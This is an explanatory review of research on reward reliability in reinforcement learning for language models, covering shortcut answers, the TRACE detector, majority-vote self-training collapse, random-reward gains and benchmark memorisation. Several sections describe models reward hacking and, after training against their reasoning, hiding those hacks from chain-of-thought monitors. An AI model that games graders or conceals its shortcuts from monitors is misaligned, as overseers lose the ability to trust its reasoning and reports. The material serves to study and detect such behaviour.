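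The method is harder to apply to ordinary questions, because an answer such as "48" has no names to change. Experimenters have to alter the question and ask again, as Wang and colleagues did with the problem ID. For multiple choice, they could shuffle the options. A model may give a different answer the second time by chance, so this version needs many questions or repeated samples.

### Guess and check on science questions

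A model can also reach a correct answer by guessing and checking, even without leaked answers or multiple-choice options. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from olympiads, a physics benchmark and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions. They call a correct solution hacked if it replaces the step the problem was meant to test with a shortcut that does not properly establish the answer. An unusual method is acceptable if it does properly establish the answer.

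One problem was to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it fitted, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out.

Another of their examples is less convincing. A problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is right. A mathematician might consider the search a sensible method. Whether it counts as a hack depends on what the problem was supposed to test, which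 the problem may not state.

To measure how common hacks are, they had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, then chose a panel of three language models to label the rest. The panel's labels matched the experts' about 75% of the time. The panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE problems. The table shows results for five of the eleven models on the competition and HLE problems.

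| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but it falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini when flagged answers don't count. The panel disagrees with experts a quarter of the time, so small changes in rank mean little.

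Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds because the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false alarms in the labelled sample, where 35% of solutions were hacks. At the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber missed hacks wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, which may be true of several of these models. The error rates probably vary with the problem, since the panel flagged so few easy solutions. A separate correction for how they chose the sample raised the estimates for the three strongest models they first tested, so the panel may well undercount hacks, though not necessarily for every model.

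They also told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of problems. Correct answers reached by a flagged shortcut fell from 6.8% to 2.0% of all attempts, while sound correct answers fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from fewer shortcut answers, but the models also produced about a tenth fewer sound solutions.

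A rule checker rewards a lucky guess as much as a proof, so reinforcement learning on final answers could encourage guessing. Ren and colleagues conjecture such a link, but they tested finished models and didn't train any. Their comparison of successive versions gives the conjecture little support. The share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4. It fell from 50.3% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% in Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8. Newer versions have probably had more reinforcement learning, but they also differ in many other ways.

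### Cutting the reasoning short

Reading a solution for mistakes does not reliably find these shortcuts, because a guess followed by a correct check contains no mistake. Ren and colleagues tried a checker that looks for incorrect steps. It found nothing wrong with 15% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53% of the sound ones for small errors.

Wang and colleagues' truncated-reasoning test, which they call TRACE, avoids judging the text. It rests on the idea that a model using a shortcut can give the rewarded answer before it has done the work. They take a response, cut off its reasoning after a certain percentage, and add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer at once. In mathematics they sample five such answers and average their rewards. They repeat this at several cut-off points. If $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward after a fraction $x$ of the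 reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \bar r(x)\,dx$$

Suppose two responses are each cut off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length. A policy that copies the problem ID might earn average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while one that solves the problem might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Averaging these values gives a rough estimate of the area under each reward curve, 0.96 for the copier and 0.36 for the solver. A response is flagged if its score is higher than the starting model's average.

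They compared the test, TRACE, with a monitor, a language model that reads the full reasoning and looks for signs of exploitation. They scored both by F1, which reaches 1 when a detector finds every case and raises no false alarms. On mathematics problems with and without the leaked ID, TRACE came close to 1.0, while a monitor with 72 billion parameters levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a smaller monitor scored below 0.1. Reasoning length and divergence from the starting model, which were the warning signs in Zhao and colleagues' run, changed in much the same way whether or not the policy was exploiting a leak.

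The monitor did better when the hint required a calculation, because the policy then had to write part of it down. It did poorly with direct hints and with a deliberately faulty rule checker that accepted any negative number. A policy trained with that checker wrote ordinary-looking solutions and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. TRACE detected this because the policy already gave negative answers when cut off early.

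The test can also help find an unknown leak. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on data in which about a quarter of the problems had the leaked ID, then sorted its responses into two groups by TRACE score. A language model that compared the groups correctly identified the ID as the leak. The language model did not identify the leak when they sorted the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

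A high score shows only that the model had the answer early. It might have copied a hint, memorized the problem in earlier training, or solved an easy problem quickly and kept writing. Using the starting model's average as the threshold is meant to account for easy problems, but reinforcement learning can make a model write more than it needs to, which would raise its scores without any shortcut. If the starting model already exploits the leak, the threshold will be too high.

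TRACE is probably least useful for multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues found that policies trained on such questions relied less on their written reasoning, presumably because they could guess from the options. Early answers are therefore normal, and the test would have trouble separating a policy that uses a hint in MMLU from one that knows the answer. For MedQA, it could still measure how much the reasoning contributes, which is still unknown for *Med-RLVR*.

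### Training that hides the shortcut

A small training run at Google suggests that penalising a policy whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut could teach it to hide shortcuts instead of giving them up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when the reward depends on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

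During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the policy was behaving better.

As a rough calculation, suppose the policy produced 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in its reasoning. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, it would have produced 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

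Google also reports a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the policy mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the idea that training on the reasoning caused the policy to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though two runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google could detect the change only because it had signs of hacking that did not depend on the reasoning.

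Developers can also train on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several such incidents. It warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake, and that later models may inherit the problem if developers use the affected reasoning to start their training.

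The same difficulty applies to TRACE. A developer could penalize high TRACE scores in the reward, but Wang and colleagues expect that the policy would then learn to use the shortcut only after writing out its full reasoning. They did not test this. If they are right, TRACE is useful for checking a policy only while developers keep it out of the reward.

Reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty on its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models in environments with exploitable rewards. When the researchers added a KL penalty, the model still learned to hack, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, possibly because the penalty favours text that the starting model would have written, and that model had seldom written about hacking.

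## Rewards from the model's own majority vote

Some training methods use no reference answers. The policy answers a question many times, a program takes the most frequent answer as the label, and every rollout that agrees with the label earns a reward of 1. These methods appeal to developers because reference answers are expensive and may not exist for the hardest questions. But when the policy's most frequent answer is wrong, training rewards that mistake and can make it more common.

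### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the right answer is 12, and eight rollouts end in 18, 18, 18, 12, 12, 20, 24 and 9. The vote makes 18 the label.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Reward from the reference answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 20, 24, 9 | 1 each | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |

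The update makes 18 more likely and 12 less likely, so 18 will probably win the next vote by more. If 18 later wins by seven votes to one, the single rollout that answers 12 gets an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight rollouts answer 18, the policy gets the full reward for a wrong answer and learns nothing more from the question.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how fast this happens. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. If the label stays fixed and training runs to its optimum, the new probability is

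$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not it is right. A real update increases the odds by less than this, but the next update increases them again. He et al. trained on four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On each problem, the majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

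If the policy's most likely answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples only strengthens the wrong vote, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out. The paper also tested whether a few samples could show which problems voting would help with, but neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about each token predicted this.

### Wrong labels and right rewards

A wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to any wrong answer that differs from it. If a fraction $m$ of rollouts give the wrong majority answer and a fraction $c$ give the right one, the share of correct rewards is $1 - m - c$. In the example, this share is only 3/8. If the wrong answers are scattered, $m$ is small and most rewards are correct.

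Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *TTRL* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the majority labels were. The most frequent answer made up 16.6% of the model's predictions.

The 92% makes the training signal look better than it was, because most of it comes from correctly giving wrong answers a reward of 0. On a mislabelled question, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and if only a sixth of the rollouts match the label, each matching rollout gets an advantage of +2.24. The policy can learn the right answer directly only from correctly labelled questions, though it may also pick up habits that help on all questions, such as finishing its answers.

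The share of correct rewards also changes as the rollouts agree more. When all the rollouts match, every reward is 1, so the share of correct rewards equals the policy's accuracy.

### Training on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains the policy on the benchmark's own questions without showing it the answers. For each question, they take the most common answer among 64 rollouts as the label and train on 32 of those rollouts. After 80 passes over AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score had risen from 12.9% to 40.2%. Scoring used the reference answers, so agreement on wrong answers could not have raised the score. However, there is evidence that this model had seen the benchmarks in earlier training.

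Llama-3.1-8B also improved, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The six models in the main comparison changed much less on GPQA-Diamond, by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. One likely reason is that GPQA-Diamond questions are multiple choice with four options. Wrong answers can fall on only three of them, so a wrong label rewards a large share of the rollouts.

The method can raise a policy's accuracy above that of its initial majority vote, which one might expect to be the limit. On problems from the AMC, another American school contest, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate than the starting model's majority vote among 16 answers. Training on one question evidently changed the model's answers to others.

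Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the same small model scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level. A model that does worse on the easiest problems than on harder ones is probably losing marks for reasons other than its mathematical ability, such as failing to finish or to present a final answer. On the easiest level, training cut the average response from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised accuracy to 71.2%.

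### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

He et al. used the same reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a much larger dataset, DAPO-17k, which has about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on the reference answers. At first the majority-vote policy did as well or better on three benchmarks, but then its accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass over the data.

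They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Runs with more votes collapsed sooner. Those with 32 rollouts per question collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed the whole pass. A larger vote identifies the policy's favourite answer more reliably, so training also pushes the policy toward that answer more consistently.

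Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a Qwen model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on another model's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct. He et al. propose using the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains. They say this test needs no reference answers, but by their own definition, identifying correct rewards requires them.

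In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose, then fell sharply, and the policy collapsed to giving the same final answer for entire batches of different questions. After ten passes, its accuracy was close to zero, though its rollouts agreed almost perfectly. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

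A single answer can spread across questions because the same weights produce all the answers. An update that makes "18" more likely on one question makes it slightly more likely on others, where it may then win the vote and be reinforced again. Ye and colleagues prove that this feedback can lead the model to give the same answer to every question. They also show that this outcome is stable, since full agreement produces no update and GRPO penalises any rollout that gives a different answer.

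Their proof uses a simplified model of the policy, but an experiment supports it. They kept the majority reward but stopped it from directly changing the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer, so it could act only on the reasoning. This prevented collapse. Applying a quarter of the usual signal to the answer tokens was still safe, but half caused a slow decline and three quarters caused rapid collapse.

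With this change and an efficient way of collecting extra votes, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, close to the 43.9% it reached with reference answers. Ordinary majority voting gave 41.4%, but that score came from the best checkpoint before the collapse, which Ye and colleagues found using a validation set with reference answers. A developer using this method might not have such a set. Blocking the signal to the answer doesn't correct a wrong label, so the policy still gets credit for reasoning that leads to the wrong majority answer.

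### Problems that got worse behind a rising average

Average accuracy can hide damage even when there is no general collapse. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems from AIME 2025 and MATH-500 through training with three models. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They got worse at another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

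The results varied greatly between models. The table shows them for MATH-500, along with each model's average accuracy.

| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Qwen3-4B gained 36 points while learning to solve almost no new problems. By Lin and colleagues' measure, it could already solve 74.4% of the problems reliably before training, and training mainly made its single answers more consistent.

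Among the problems that Llama stopped solving or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Problems that got worse rarely recovered because the reward favors the majority answer. Once the right answer is in the minority, every update makes it rarer, until no rollout contains it.

However, the Llama figures are hard to reconcile. If 53.8% of the problems got worse, the other 46.2% could contribute at most 46.2 points to the average. For the average to reach 52.1%, at least 11% of the answers to the damaged problems would have to be right. Yet Lin and colleagues report that the right answer appeared in only 3.3% of samples once the vote had settled. The accuracy may come from an earlier checkpoint or different sampling settings, so it is unclear how well the average hid the damage at the end of the run.

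Ye and colleagues' results give separate evidence for the pattern. They also applied TTRL to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on five mathematics benchmarks, and report that its average fell from 36.92 to 35.09. They describe this as a fall in the accuracy of single answers, but the figure averages two different measures. Separating them gives a clearer result:

| Average over five benchmarks | Before | After |
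|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single answers | 27.6% | 33.2% |
| Problems solved in at least one of several attempts | 46.3% | 37.0% |

The policy became more accurate on average but could solve fewer problems. On the AMC problems, single-answer accuracy rose from 17.5% to 21.1%, while the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 49.4% to 31.3%. A developer who looked only at single-answer accuracy would see steady progress.

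Lin and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no reference answers: the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. This share rises while answers compete and falls before accuracy does. It also falls when the policy settles on right answers, so a fall indicates that the labels are becoming fixed but not whether they are right. Lin and colleagues use the share to reduce or skip updates on risky problems and to give a small reward to common minority answers. Llama's average over four benchmarks was 29.2% with these changes and 24.1% under ordinary TTRL.

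### Dataset size and training length

Zuo and colleagues trained on small benchmarks, while most of the collapses occurred on large training sets. To test whether size explained the difference, He and colleagues drew subsets of different sizes from DAPO-17k and trained on each for 600 steps. The table shows their runs alongside the others. The numbers of passes in the 600-step runs are calculated from their batch size of 32.

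| Study | Questions | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 30 | 80 | accuracy rose |
| He and colleagues | 32 | 600 | stable |
| He and colleagues | 128 | 150 | stable |
| Zuo and colleagues, MATH-500 | 500 | 10 | accuracy rose |
| He and colleagues | 512 | 38 | collapsed |
| Ye and colleagues, MATH | 7,500 | 10 | collapsed |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings | about 17,000 | 4 | collapsed |

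The runs with 32 questions repeated each question far more often than any other run, so repetition alone does not cause collapse. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32 and 512 questions using three random seeds, and got the same result each time. They suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally. In their runs, the policy drifted about twice as far from the starting model with 512 questions as with 32, which supports this explanation.

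Another explanation is that training on a small set effectively stops early. With 32 questions, all the rollouts for each question soon give the same answer, so the advantages are zero. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, so the policy keeps changing. Both explanations fit the results, and measuring how many questions still produce an update at each step would help to distinguish between them.

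The safe number of questions must also depend on how long training lasts and how hard the questions are. Zuo and colleagues succeeded with the 500 questions in MATH-500, almost as many as the 512 in the run that collapsed, but they made only 10 passes through them, and the questions are comparatively easy. Gupta and Joshi report that the majority answer in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 and 73% of AIME 2024.

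Training can also be stable when the labels are wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, and trained it only on those. After 100 steps every label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The model cannot have learned the right answers from these labels, so a gain on other questions does not show that the labels were right.

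### A small amount of outside checking

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that finding or correcting some of the errors in majority labels generally requires outside supervision. But fairly little supervision may be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers obtained reference answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the problems at random.

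Another method accepts the majority answer only if it has a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained on reference answers. An answer with a valid proof can still be wrong, because the program that translates the problem into Lean can misstate it. About 15% of the answers that passed this check were wrong.

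Even a checker that is often wrong can help if it changes the weight of votes without discarding any. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that a software tool approves. Only 25% to 39% of the approved answers were right, but Gupta and Joshi report that the weighted vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the unapproved answers made results worse.

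Suppose five rollouts give 12, which is right, one gives 9, and the tool approves only the 9. If unapproved answers don't count, 9 becomes the label. If an approved answer counts as three votes, 12 still wins by five to three. In the earlier example, where 18 led 12 by three votes to two, this weighting would correct the label if the tool approved only the two 12s, because they would count as six votes.

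On some tasks the policy can check its own answers, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy proposed an expression, then judged in a separate prompt whether the expression followed the rules and reached the target. Around step 200 the share of correct rewards dipped as the policy began to exploit its own judgments, but it recovered, and the true reward kept rising. An instruction-tuned model went from just over 60% to over 80%. The less capable base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tested, so this method, too, depends on how well the starting model can check its work.

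## Benchmark gains from random rewards

Benchmark scores can also rise sharply when the reward has nothing to do with the answers. In these experiments, a program gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The policy could not exploit grader errors, because nothing it wrote changed its chance of a reward. A rule checker scored its benchmark answers against the correct ones, so the policy really was getting more questions right. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the policy had learned any mathematics.

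Training on random rewards should have no effect, according to the formula for random grading errors in the first section. A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so the factor that scales the training signal, $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, is zero.

### Random, format-only and wrong-label rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on the DeepScaleR problems, changing only the reward between runs. Besides rewarding correct answers and rewarding at random, they tried a format reward, which went to every response that put something in the box for the final answer, right or wrong. They also tried a wrong-label reward, for which they selected questions where the model's most frequent answer was wrong and rewarded only the responses that gave that answer.

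The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Wrong labels | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format only | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The MATH-500 gains are from step 300, the end of training, and the ranking of the rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150, the policy trained with the format reward scored 71.4% and the one trained with random rewards scored 65.0%.

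The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Correct rewards clearly raised the score more than the other rewards, which changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels might help, neither of which applies to random rewards. First, many wrong labels are close to the right value, so they reward mostly sound reasoning. Second, a response can match a label only if it finishes and states an answer.

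The policy gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, whether each response had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a random reward. At 0.1%, only about one question in each batch of 64 would have had a rewarded response among its 16 rollouts, and the other questions would have produced no update. With no rewards at all, the score did not change.

The effect did not appear in most other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random, format-only and wrong-label rewards, and the OLMo models gained significantly only with correct ones. Even the Qwen2.5 models not specialised for mathematics improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

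### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did and that training might have made more common. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code. The model had no means of running code, so it also wrote out what it expected the program to print. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it did not. (One of the paper's tables gives the second figure as 35.0%, which does not fit the overall score of 49.4%.)

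With random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose as high as 95.6%. On average across the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from plain language to code.

To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15.0 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. In a second test, they trained the model without rewarding any response that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping, but the wrong-label reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Writing code therefore accounts for a large part of the effect but not all of it. They report the second test for format, wrong-label and correct rewards but not for random rewards, for which it would have been most informative.

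The same idea helps explain the failures on other models. The Llama models rarely or never wrote code, so they had no coding habit to strengthen. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its responses, but those responses were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its responses in plain language. The format reward made this model worse, but its score rose by 8.9 points when the reward also excluded code.

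### How clipping could favour existing habits

Random rewards would still need some way to strengthen a habit. Rewarding mostly right answers does not do this on average, because GRPO compares each answer with its group. When rewards are random and most rewarded answers are right, most penalised answers are right too, so the two effects cancel.

Shao and colleagues found a place where they don't quite cancel. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, eight in their runs, and limits how much credit a token can earn as its probability changes. Let $u$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the rollout, $A$ the advantage, and $\varepsilon$ the limit, here 0.2. The algorithm maximises

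$$\min\big(uA,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any $u$ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. Once the clipped term is the smaller one, changing the token's probability no longer changes the objective, and the update for that token disappears. This happens to positive advantages when $u$ is too high and to negative ones when it is too low:

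| Change in the token's probability | Update if $A$ is positive | Update if $A$ is negative | Average with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by more than 20% | up | none | up |
| Within 20% | up | down | none |
| Up by more than 20% | none | down | down |

The bias comes from the first and last rows, where only one of two opposite updates remains. That update moves the token's probability back toward its earlier value.

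This pull affects common and rare tokens differently. Clipping can't pull down a token with a probability of 0.85, because its limit would be 1.02, but it pulls down a token with a probability of 0.02 once that probability rises above 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that training therefore shifts probability toward what the model already tends to write. However, clipping pulls the common token up only if its probability falls below 0.68, so most of the effect probably comes from holding rare tokens down.

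Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO shifted probability toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

The evidence from the language model itself is mixed. The average probability of the policy's tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed about the same without it. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and found no reliable gain in accuracy. But two of these ways made one update per batch instead of eight, so the policy may have changed less. When they switched clipping off directly, the results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation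 and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Gains without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and concluded that clipping is not the cause. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, at the settings used, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

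That comparison of sizes is less decisive than it looks because, with random rewards, the ordinary updates point in random directions and mostly cancel, while the correction could push the same way every time. If it always did, a correction one seventeenth the size of the ordinary updates would match their combined effect after about 17², or 290, updates. Shao and colleagues made that many updates in fewer than 40 training steps.

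The training runs are stronger evidence. MATH-500 accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Chen and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when the policy's output is more varied. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case, so the gain does not require the policy to concentrate on its most likely responses.

The two groups used the same model and training problems but different prompts. Since this model's score depends heavily on the prompt, that difference alone might explain why they disagree about the effect of clipping.

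Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. Suppose $c$ of the $G$ rollouts for a question are right. With correct rewards, the right rollouts together score above the group average by

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

Chen and colleagues calculate how much of this advantage random rewards remove on average, and point out that the loss shrinks as $c$ rises above half of $G$. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when fourteen are right. But the average loss has the same formula as the advantage itself, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average for every model, strong or weak. The calculation helps explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises.

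Their experiments do show gains outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained further on output from DeepSeek's R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. It then collapsed around step 150 as its updates grew out of control. With clipping, it made a comparable gain. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved when trained on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress on the same problems, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains on the easier DeepScaleR set.

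Chen and colleagues take the Llama result as evidence that contamination does not explain the gains. But they also write that both the model's base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so the run does not test what happens without it. They cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, and models of this kind write long responses, so some of the improvement may have come from shorter answers that finished before the cutoff.

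### Completing test questions from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for contamination by giving models only the beginning of a benchmark question and checking whether they reproduced the rest exactly and gave the right answer.

One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only the first 40% of the problem, which stops before any mention of $2^{24}$, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the missing words and worked through the problem to the correct answer, 7. Given the same text, Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

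The table shows how often each model exactly completed a question from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the same share of the text, correctly answered 44.4% of MATH-500 questions and none from AIME 2025.

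The test needs a second model for comparison, because models can often guess how a sentence ends. Given 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions and three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The test can also miss contamination when a model was trained on a worked solution to a differently worded version of a question, because the model could then give the answer without being able to reproduce the benchmark's text.

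The results show that the model had memorised much of MATH-500, but they don't show that random rewards raised the score by bringing out those memories. Shao and colleagues report that the model still answers common benchmark problems correctly when the numbers change, which it could not do by reciting stored answers. When they retold the same problems as different stories, it stopped writing code. Both findings seem to fit memory of a type of solution better than memory of particular answers.

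### A benchmark of random arithmetic

To see what random rewards do without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Their benchmark, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers up to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in expressions of one to 20 steps. One five-step example is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

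The model is very unlikely to have seen any particular expression before. But it would also seldom get every decimal right, so a reward for exact answers would almost always be zero. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, it is

$$1 - \tfrac12\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - \tfrac12\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,586 to the example would earn nearly 1. An answer of 8,000, which is off by 586, would still earn about 0.47, because the error is small relative to the correct value.

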